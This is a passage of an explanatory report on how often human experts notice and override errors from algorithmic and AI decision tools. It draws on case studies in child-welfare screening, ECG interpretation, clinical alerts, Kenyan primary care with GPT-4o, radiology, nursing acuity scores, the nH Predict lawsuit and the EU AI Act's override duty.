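In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, using predictions of whether a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score was 18 or more, the report carried a "mandatory screen-in" label. Despite the name, a worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

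Some time after the launch, it emerged that database queries had been sending the model zeros in place of some real values, so workers had seen some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Workers investigated 66% of the reports that carried the mandatory label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the gap between correctly and mistakenly labeled reports is larger than 9 points.

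Call workers also seem to have compensated for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that the call workers had good reasons to be more concerned about the first group.

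Besides seeing the score, the workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the county's records, which held the correct values even when the model had received zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this experience may have mattered, and ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well. The tool displayed only the score. Showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, or persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the original records.

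This evidence does not establish that workers noticed the wrong scores. The mislabelled reports were less worrying on average, so a worker who ignored the score and relied only on the call would also investigate fewer of them. The workers as a group did not ignore the tool. Before the launch they investigated 58% of the reports that would have deserved the mandatory label, compared with 71% afterwards. But a worker could give the score some weight and the call more without ever suspecting a fault.

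Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even if the removal score was more than 12 points too low. A falsely low score should not make workers more likely to investigate, yet the rate for these reports was apparently above the 58% from before the launch, which is hard to explain. Perhaps the fault mostly affected families with long histories in the county's records, whose risk was obvious without a score. The researchers couldn't check how workers had treated such reports before the launch, because nobody can reproduce the fault on the older data.

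The 57% is not an error rate. "Wrong" here means that a score differed from the one the model should have produced, and even that intended score can be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger. Workers also investigated about 45% of all reports, so they would probably have investigated many of the mislabelled ones anyway.

### False heart-rhythm diagnoses that physicians left in place

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. The software in most ECG machines adds a suggested diagnosis, which stands unless a physician corrects it. One common suggestion is atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Many patients with this diagnosis take anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding.

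Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) re-read 2,298 ECGs that software had labelled as atrial fibrillation (*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*). The label was wrong for 382 of the 1,085 patients, and for 92 of them (24%) the physician who ordered the test didn't correct it. As a result, 39 patients began inappropriate treatment and 90 had unnecessary tests. The researchers report these as 10% and 24% of the 382 mislabelled patients; they are 42% and 98% of the 92 whose labels went uncorrected.

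Another 43 patients, some of whom may also be among the 39, received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, which comes and goes. This label is particularly hard to remove because a later ECG with a normal rhythm doesn't contradict it.

Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, did a similar study in Swedish primary care. (Atrial flutter is a related rhythm that physicians treat with the same anticoagulants.)

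| | Bogun and colleagues | Lindow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Hospital | 31 primary care centres |
| Patients with a false diagnosis from the software | 382 of 1,085 (35%) | 89 of 988 (9%) |
| False diagnoses that physicians left in place | 92 of 382 (24%) | 36 of 77 with a recorded reading (47%) |
| Inappropriate treatment | 39 patients, including rhythm drugs and anticoagulants | 12 patients, anticoagulants |

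The Swedish software was more accurate, but physicians left a larger share of its errors in place. They corrected 41 false diagnoses among 988 patients. If they never rejected a true one, their override rate was about 4%. A manager might have found that reassuring for software that was right 91% of the time, although nearly half of its known errors stood. (The real override rate is unknown, because the researchers looked up patient records only where the software had been wrong.)

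Neither study measured how often physicians would have misread the same ECGs without the software. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues in which residents read 57% of ECGs correctly without a computer diagnosis and 48% with a wrong one. If the same was true in Sweden, the software caused only a minority of physicians' mistakes on these ECGs, and the rest happened because the ECGs were hard to read. About half of the false diagnoses involved extra heartbeats that made an otherwise normal rhythm irregular, and in some cases the waves needed for the right diagnosis were barely visible.

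In nine of the Swedish cases, the physician asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time. A physician who asks for help probably suspects an error but doesn't know the right answer. If those nine are among the 41 corrections, physicians who didn't ask corrected 32 of the other 68 cases. Some of the physicians who left the remaining 36 uncorrected may also have had doubts, but the patient records don't show whether they did.

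The physician has a harder task than the call workers in Allegheny County. A call worker only has to choose between two answers, and can use information that the score left out. The physician has to work out the true rhythm from the same recording that the software misread, which takes skill that many general practitioners don't have.

None of the 12 patients who wrongly received anticoagulants in Sweden had a major bleed, but that would be likely even if the drugs were as risky as usual. The researchers put the rate of major bleeding at 2.9 to 4.3 per 100 patients per year. At that rate, 12 patients treated for a full year would have 0.3 to 0.5 major bleeds on average, and a 60% to 70% chance of having none. Someone later corrected the diagnosis in at least five of the 12, so those patients may have taken the drugs for less than a year.

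### When disagreeing takes effort

Experts need skill but no permission to correct an ECG diagnosis. Other systems are deliberately designed to make disagreement harder, which affects both what experts do and how the records should be interpreted.

Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the most informative example in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of an alert with a very high override rate. The alert was for American primary care patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. When a physician opened the patient's chart, the alert recommended a drug and a blood test, with both orders already ticked. To continue, the physician had to accept the alert, postpone it to the next visit or override it with a reason.

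In the trial that tested the alert, 49.9% of patients whose physicians saw it received an action in line with its advice, compared with 34.6% of patients in usual care. Blood pressure also fell by significantly more in the group with the alert. These differences appeared even though physicians overrode the alert 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared (59.6%) and postponed it 182 times (14.6%).

The reasons for overriding help explain this. In 650 of the 742 overrides (88%), the physician promised to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Many presumably agreed the patient might need a drug but wouldn't prescribe it before the visit began. One wrote "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Physicians could still order the drug later through the ordinary menus, and the system would have counted the alert as overridden.

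Some overrides corrected bad advice. One physician typed "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the recommended type of drug had previously caused dangerous swelling in the patient. Another wrote that the patient didn't have chronic kidney disease. The 59.6% includes both these corrections and overrides by physicians who only wanted to take a second blood pressure reading.

The options on the screen also affected the count. Physicians could postpone the alert without giving a reason, which made postponing easy when they were busy, and in 18 of the 182 cases the physician did so more than once. Without this option, some of those responses would have been overrides or acceptances, even if the physicians' opinions of the advice were the same.

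Acceptance was not a clear sign of agreement either. Physicians often accepted recommended orders but didn't sign them, and they signed only about a third of the accepted blood tests. In four cases a physician seems to have signed a drug order by mistake, and the patient pointed it out. One patient had found losartan, a blood pressure drug, on their medication list and wrote that they had never taken it. A physician could approve any of these four orders without having decided anything, which was also a weakness of the pre-filled labels in earlier experiments.

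Poland's system for profiling unemployed people shows why low override rates would be equally hard to interpret. From 2014, job centres used an algorithm to sort people by "employment potential", and their profile determined what help they could get. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile, which in practice reduced their chances of getting help.

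Many of the profiles were probably poor. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, a statistical method for measuring personal traits. The designers had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analyses.

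In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. So if counsellors at these centres confirmed most profiles, that would be little evidence that they believed them. A counsellor who thinks the whole system is useless may see no point in correcting one profile, or may not know which profile would be right when the categories make little sense.

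The counsellor's judgement mattered more because the client had few other protections. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal, although some complained under administrative law. In the ECG cases, a cardiologist or an anticoagulation clinic could still catch an error that the first physician had not corrected.

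### Wrong advice in clinics without specialists

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in richer countries. In Kenya, clinical officers provide much of the primary care. They complete a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to ask. AI advice could help them more than it helps a specialist, but they may also find it harder to replace a bad recommendation with a better one.

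Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers. In 2024 it added a button to its medical record system that sent the patient's notes to GPT-4o and returned advice on diagnosis and treatment. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of Kenyan physicians review 1,469 consultations in which clinicians had used the button.

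The advice was mostly good. Some mistakes were easy to spot, such as reading "FGC" (fair general condition) as female genital circumcision. But the panel judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained a harmful recommendation, most often an inappropriate drug. Clinicians appeared to adopt 58% of these, 25 in full and 42 in part. By contrast, they removed a risk from their own first notes in only 22% of the cases where the AI could have helped them.

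Agweyu and colleagues call for research into why clinicians appeared more than twice as likely to follow harmful advice as helpful advice. When they re-examined the 37 most serious cases, most were omissions, for instance where the AI had endorsed a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who did nothing in such a case counted as following the advice. Following helpful advice usually means changing something, and clinicians changed nothing in 62% of all consultations. Inertia alone could therefore explain much of the gap.

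A researcher could test this by separating the 115 responses into those that endorsed the clinician's existing plan and those that proposed something new. Only the second group would show how often clinicians gave up a safe plan for a harmful one. In the first group, the AI's endorsement could still cause harm by reassuring a clinician who might otherwise have reconsidered, but measuring this would require similar consultations without AI.

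Follow-up reviews found no patient who had come to harm because of the harmful recommendations. The panel's judgements were somewhat uncertain, and one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 most serious cases.

### What happened to patients in a randomised trial

Penda then redesigned the tool to check the notes automatically and display a green, yellow or red light, with red for critical concerns. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes an early study of this version across 39,849 visits, in which clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper had several authors from Penda, and fewer errors in the notes don't necessarily mean healthier patients.

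In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the redesigned tool. They then telephoned patients to find out whether treatment had failed within 14 days. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

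| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the main analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went into hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The difference in treatment failure was not statistically significant. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. At one clinic, the group with AI saw 1,088 patients and the other group saw 401. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients.

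This is good evidence that the tool did not do great harm overall, but weaker evidence about how much harm its wrong advice did, because the benefits of its good advice could have hidden that harm.

A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. If clinicians followed 58% of these, as in the earlier review, and one in ten of those patients had a treatment failure as a result, there would be two or three extra failures per 1,000 red alerts, far too few for this trial to detect. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, and they estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

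In this trial, clinicians' reluctance to follow good advice may have been the bigger problem. The panel judged 918 of the 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe, and the other 82 to be neutral or worse. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and rejected it in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 232 of these were rejections, so in at least 484 the clinician had followed the advice at least in part. In at least 402 of those, the advice was safe and the panel still disapproved, most likely because the clinician had followed only part of it.

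Reviewers of the clinical notes were also more likely to judge diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when clinicians had AI, with odds about 70% higher for each. But the tool let clinicians copy its suggestions into the notes, so some of this improvement may come from the AI's wording rather than a change in patients' care.

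## Interviews, surveys and lawsuits about pressure to accept

Interviews, surveys and court documents can sometimes show whether an expert noticed an error or why they let it stand, which an override log can't. But people misremember, and many of those who describe these systems have something at stake, such as a nurses' union that wants more staff or a software company that wants customers.

### Intensive-care clinicians who took part of the advice

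Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while making decisions about four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using real patients' records. For each patient, the clinicians chose whether to increase, reduce or not change fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). In three cases they saw a recommendation from the AI Clinician, a well-known model that other researchers had trained on past patients. Sivaraman and colleagues picked moments when the model's advice differed from what clinicians had usually done.

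| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Never changed a decision because of it |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took some parts and rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either accepted it whole or decided alone |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

The largest group of clinicians adapted the recommendations, so a count of acceptances and overrides would misdescribe what they did. One clinician didn't object to the recommended vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Another decided to start vasopressors as recommended, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and added some.

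At least one clinician accepted the AI's advice without being convinced that their own choice was wrong. They said they would have tried fluids if they had been working alone, but they accepted the advice to give vasopressors: "I'm comfortable doing what they say. I think it's a coin toss anyway." This is sensible if the two treatments are equally good, but it would look the same in a log if one of them were much worse.

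Clinicians were less accommodating when the advice looked strange. The model's middle level of fluids was only 75 millilitres over four hours, and one clinician compared it to "sprinkling water on her".

Overall, the clinicians chose the same combination of treatments as the AI in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice and 33% when they didn't, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. Seeing the advice also seemed to move clinicians away from the usual choice of senior physicians, which they matched in 50% of decisions with AI and 63% without. Some of that gap is probably an artefact, because the researchers defined the usual choice using decisions that senior physicians made without AI, and those decisions also count towards the 63%.

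Nobody knows which treatment was right for these patients, so the study can't show how often clinicians recognised an error. Eleven of them said that when they were unsure, they would want to examine the patient next, for instance by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. They couldn't do this in the study, but a clinician at the bedside could if they had time.

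### Radiologists who could not question a result

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for more than 500 hours over ten months. They also conducted 33 interviews, some of them short conversations between cases. The radiologists were also training students and often explained their reasoning aloud, so the researchers could hear doubts that nobody had written down.

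Three departments used AI tools that gave no reasons for their results. Radiologists in each department formed an opinion before opening the AI's result, and the two differed in most cases.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scan with many thin slices | Eight mammogram images | One X-ray of the hand |
| Usual response to a disagreement | Examined the marked area again and often changed the diagnosis | Looked briefly and dismissed the AI's result | Compared the same images again and kept their own answer |

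When the AI marked three spots that one lung radiologist hadn't flagged, he rechecked the scan, accepted two and rejected the third. The breast radiologists had far less time, with more than 100 patients a day and under three minutes for each. Their tool also marked a lot of harmless tissue, and one of them said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it".

The bone-age department is the most interesting one for this subject because its software put the AI's estimate in the report before the radiologist opened the case. Clinicians in the experiment by Levy and colleagues let some wrong pre-filled labels stand, but these radiologists rarely adopted the AI's figure when it differed from theirs. One judged a boy's bones to be between 8 and 9 years old and then saw that the AI's estimate was close to 10. She checked the X-ray and the reference book again, found nothing new and kept her answer. The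 results may differ because she formed her own answer before reading the AI's, whereas Levy and colleagues' participants saw the label first.

She and her colleagues noticed disagreements with the tool, which weren't necessarily errors. One radiologist wondered, "Maybe it's just me and I don't know how to read bone ages." Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term patient outcomes, so they couldn't determine whether the tool or the radiologist was right. In published tests, the tool had matched radiologists' judgement of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of cases. They could still disagree often about the exact age, because the tool gave ages in years and months while the radiologists worked in whole years. Two estimates can differ by several months and both fall in the normal range, so many of the disagreements may not have mattered to the child.

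Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that radiologists in the breast and bone-age departments mostly accepted or ignored AI results blindly. In nearly all the cases they describe from those departments, the radiologists ignored the AI result, so the study is much better evidence about rejection than about acceptance. It also took place in 2019 at a well-funded hospital with highly trained staff. A less confident radiologist who can't check an AI result might accept it over their own judgment.

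Radiologists seem to have needed further information to check the AI's suggestions. Lung radiologists could scroll through neighbouring slices of the scan and adjust the contrast until they understood why the AI might have marked a spot. The bone-age radiologists had only one X-ray and a book, and they had already looked at both. The researchers found that the bone-age software could show which parts of the X-ray had influenced its estimate, but the hospital hadn't installed this feature.

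### Nurses whose tool rejected their photographs

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) draws on observations of and interviews with nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were using an AI tool to screen photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. At some clinics, nurses had an answer that the tool wouldn't accept. The visits took place over eight months, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Google developed the tool and employed the researchers, and its interest in a good result makes the problems they reported more credible.

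Before the tool arrived, a nurse assessed each photograph and sent it to an eye specialist for review. Most nurses told Beede and colleagues that they felt comfortable judging whether there was any disease, but not how severe it was. The tool graded only high-quality photographs and rejected about a fifth of the 1,838 that nurses submitted in the first six months. Some clinics had no properly darkened room, which made good photographs hard to take.

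Some nurses said they could read blurry photographs that the tool had rejected. The screening study's rules still required them to refer those patients to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a day of travel for the patient. Letting a tool decline to answer is one of the safeguards against poor suggestions discussed earlier, but here it passed the decision from the nurse to an off-site specialist. The researchers later arranged for eye specialists to review the rejected photographs.

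The nurses may have been wrong about some of those images, since early damage is easy to miss in a blurred photograph. The study shows that they felt overruled, but it didn't compare their readings of the rejected photographs with a specialist's, so it doesn't show whether their answers would have been safe to use.

### Nurses who say they can't change a score

American hospitals use software to estimate patients' acuity, meaning how ill they are and how much nursing they need. In early 2024, National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed nurses about this software and received more than 2,300 responses. Half of the respondents said their employer used such software. Of those, 69% said their own assessments had conflicted with the software's, according to ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools*.

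Many nurses also said they could not override the software when they disagreed with how it had categorised something. *Risky Business*, by the union National Nurses United, puts the share at 29%. Advisory Board (2024) reported that it was 40% among nurses whose hospitals used automated predictions of patients' outcomes, complications and discharge needs.

The survey can't show how many of the scores were wrong, because it had no reference answers and a nurse who disagreed with one score a year could have given the same response as one who disagreed every day. Some nurses who said they couldn't change a score may have had a way to do so that nobody had shown them. That makes little difference to a patient, but the remedy for a missing option is different from the remedy for one that nurses don't know about.

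The union has a direct interest in these scores, because hospitals use them to decide how many nurses to schedule. It campaigns for legal limits on the number of patients per nurse and has fought hospital algorithms since the early 2000s (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*). Nurses who dislike the software were probably more likely to fill in the survey.

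The specific complaints are more informative than the percentages because a hospital could check them. In the union's magazine, nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, say that Epic's acuity system underestimates treatments that require repeated visits to the room, such as continuous bladder irrigation. The system works from what nurses have typed, and nurses with very ill patients fall behind on typing. If this is right, the scores underestimate need most when nurses are busiest. One Kaiser nurse also told National Nurses United that she taught patients throughout their stay but got credit for it only once they had a discharge order.

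A wrong score can also weaken a nurse's argument with a manager. In *I'm a neurology ICU nurse*, Kennedy and Cockerell describe a hospital that replaced a score nurses understood with one that ran "on a scale of one to infinity". Kennedy, the nurse, says that he and his colleagues could no longer point to a number to show that a patient needed a dedicated nurse. He had nothing else that would count as evidence, though he doesn't describe accepting the score as correct.

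*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, gives a similar picture. It opens with a fictional nurse, a composite based on real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for someone with the power to override an AI scheduling system and finds nobody. Wells and Park drew on focus groups and a workshop as well as industry and news sources for their inventory of tools. This method is good for finding what kinds of problem exist, but the composite can't show how common they are. The institute's stated aims include worker dignity and democratic accountability, and it is openly critical of the companies that sell these tools.

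Hospitals and vendors describe the tools more favourably. Nurses often complained about Epic's sepsis alarm, and later evaluations found it much less accurate than advertised. Epic replied that studies in clinical settings had found better outcomes with the alarm and that a newer version performs better, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. Advocate Health, a hospital group, wrote in Fierce Healthcare's *AI won't fix nurse burnout. Nurses will* that its nurses helped design its system and that they review and edit every note the AI drafts. But most of the union's complaints are about scores rather than notes that nurses can change.

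A survey by the consulting firm McKinsey seems to contradict the union's. In McKinsey's *Nurses share promise and pitfalls of AI*, between 63% and 70% of nurses rated each of eight uses of AI "very helpful". However, no more than 37% were very familiar with any of them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a quarter of the nurses gave the top rating to uses they didn't know well. They were probably rating what AI might do for them. The union asked about software that nurses already had, so both surveys could be accurate. (McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has an interest too.)

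### Therapists who correct AI-written notes

An AI-written note is a pre-filled record in which each sentence may be wrong. HealthDay (2026) published a KFF Health News report on Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, California. His employer had introduced software from Abridge that listens to sessions and writes notes on them. Boyer said he and his colleagues end up correcting the notes because the software misses emotional tone. A manic patient's way of speaking can matter more than the words.

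Boyer notices these errors and fixes them. He can also mostly ignore the software and write the note himself. He worries that this won't last. If managers schedule more patients because they expect the software to save time, he will have less time for each correction. A therapist in that position could still notice the errors but no longer fix all of them.

This is one therapist's account, and other clinicians like such tools. The report cites a study of five hospitals in which the doctors who used AI note-taking most were saving more than half an hour a day after a year. It also cites a comparison of 11 products for the Veterans Health Administration, in which the AI's notes were worse than notes written by people across five simulated visits. Missing information was a particular concern. An omission is harder to correct than a wrong statement because the clinician has to remember what was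 said and notice that it is missing.

A Kaiser spokesperson replied that the company doesn't require clinicians to use AI. Abridge said that after releasing a model it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments. But edit counts have the same weakness as override rates, since they would also fall if Boyer became too busy to correct the notes. Abridge also compares new versions directly with old ones, which could reveal a problem that edit counts miss, but only if someone checks the notes against the recorded conversation.

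### The nH Predict lawsuit

Managers can also press staff to follow a prediction. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, America's largest health insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private companies provide Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people over 65.

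The plaintiffs claim that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to deny care that the insurance should have covered. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that customers paid for a proper review of their claims and got nH Predict instead. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, in which internal documents reportedly showed that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected.

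For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee who allowed even one more day would miss it. If it applied instead to the average across many patients, an employee could add three days for one patient only by removing three days elsewhere. Either way, an employee might recognise a poor prediction and know a better one, but still have a reason not to use it.

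UnitedHealthcare replies that medical directors, not AI, make coverage decisions, and that they follow Medicare's criteria (Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*). A spokesperson for Optum, the part of UnitedHealth Group that owns naviHealth, called the tool a guide for telling families and providers what care a patient may need, and said that the lawsuit "has no merit" (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

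This reply doesn't directly address the allegation about the 1% goal. The company's description of who decides and STAT's report of the goal could both be accurate, because a medical director could make every final decision while relying on a case file prepared by an employee told to stay close to the prediction.

The court has not ruled on whether UnitedHealth used the program improperly. In February 2025 it dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The judge later confirmed that the surviving contract claims cover only breaches of the terms in the insurance documents, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). Pressure on employees therefore matters to the case only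 as far as it helps show that UnitedHealth broke its promises to customers in those documents.

The evidence about employees may still come out. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs requested, in whole or in part, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The documents cover how the algorithm works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' judgement, as HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) explains. The most useful records for studying experts would show how often employees asked for more days than the program projected, and what happened to those employees afterwards.

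In the latest dispute, UnitedHealth asked on 10 August 2026 to add a defence based on a doctrine that limits challenges to prices filed with regulators. The plaintiffs opposed the request a week later, saying it came over a year after the deadline. The court had not yet approved the case as a class action, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request approval. Motions to decide the case without a trial are due by 29 July 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

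According to the Becker's article *Judge dismisses UnitedHealth's defamation lawsuit against the Guardian*, two reports by the health department's inspector general found that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS Health refused requests for several kinds of care after a hospital stay more often than their peers, and both reports flagged naviHealth's role. A high refusal rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the algorithm caused the refusals or that employees disagreed with them.

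### Blame for overriding and blame for accepting

An earlier section argued that an expert may accept a label they think is wrong if a mistaken override would bring more blame than a mistaken acceptance. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked 1,334 American adults to imagine being jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The share who held the radiologist liable depended on what they read about the AI:

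| What the AI had done | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Found the abnormality that the radiologist missed | 73% | 79% |
| Nothing, because the radiologist didn't use AI | 56% | 65% |
| Missed it too | 50% | 64% |

Experts who wrongly overrode the AI were blamed more than those who wrongly accepted its answer. We can put these figures into the earlier formula for an expert who wants only to avoid blame, using the top row as the blame for a wrong override and the bottom row as the blame for a wrong acceptance. The expert would need to be about 59% sure that the AI was wrong before overriding it on the brain bleed, and 55% sure for lung cancer, compared with 50% if the blame were equal. That is a fairly modest push towards acceptance, and it matters only when the expert is close to undecided.

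The calculation treats all mistakes alike, though, and the experiment covered only missed disease. If a radiologist follows a false alarm, the patient may have a needless scan or biopsy, which is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed cancer. These figures therefore probably understate the pressure to accept alarms. When the AI reports nothing, the fear of missing a cancer gives radiologists a reason to reject its result. A breast radiologist told Lebovitz and colleagues that if an area worried you, you couldn't cancel a biopsy because the AI had classified it as normal. In the brain-bleed version of the experiment, jurors were also more lenient when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

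Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied AI treatment advice in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an experiment with 2,000 American adults. Physicians reduced their risk of liability by accepting the AI's advice when it recommended standard care, but rejecting unusual advice and giving standard care did not protect them in the same way. Both experiments used written scenarios, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together.

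Experts can also be blamed for accepting a poor suggestion. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer of software for detecting heart abnormalities escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful-death case because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Such terms leave doctors responsible for errors they may have had no way to find. One lung radiologist told Lebovitz and colleagues that she kept reading every scan closely because "at the end of the day, you're still responsible."

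*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on a November 2026 issue brief from the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians. The brief divides responsibility among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. In it, the AMA argues that physicians can't be expected to prevent AI from causing harm when much of the system is outside their control. Later that month, the AMA called for laws to protect physicians whose patients are injured even though the physician used an AI product as intended. If a hospital or insurer requires the product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for the resulting errors.

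In one of the AMA's examples, an AI system makes a plausible recommendation using incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician can't see what information it used and has no alternative. Blaming the physician would do little to prevent the next error, since a more careful physician would have had no alternative either. It would do more good to hold whoever can fix the inputs responsible.

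Reducing the blame for accepting a wrong AI suggestion could discourage experts from overriding errors they notice, because accepting becomes the safer choice unless wrong overrides are protected too. Suppose both mistakes originally brought equal blame and the law halved the blame for wrongly accepting. An expert who cared only about blame would then need to be 67% sure the AI was wrong before overriding it, up from 50%. A law could avoid this by protecting physicians who depart from the AI for a reason they record at the time.

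Each group's position suits its own interests. Physicians want to move liability to companies and employers. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor how their systems perform, and the device makers' association opposes new monitoring duties that aren't based on a product's actual risk.

### The European duty to allow an override

European law addresses one reason experts accept AI errors, which is that they aren't allowed to depart from the output. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems classed as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

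These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

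A hospital would have trouble meeting this standard if 40% of its nurses couldn't change a prediction from a high-risk system. A high-risk system that accepted only the labels on its own list would also have trouble meeting it.

The duty helps less when someone is allowed to override the output but lacks the time or is under pressure not to. The breast radiologists with three minutes per patient were free to disregard the AI, and an insurance employee with a 1% goal might be too, on paper. Regulators and courts will have to settle whether "authority" under Article 26 requires enough time to check an output, or protection from a manager's target. Software that drafts notes or suggests billing codes may not count as high-risk at all, in which case the duty wouldn't cover the clinician choosing a label for "echo".
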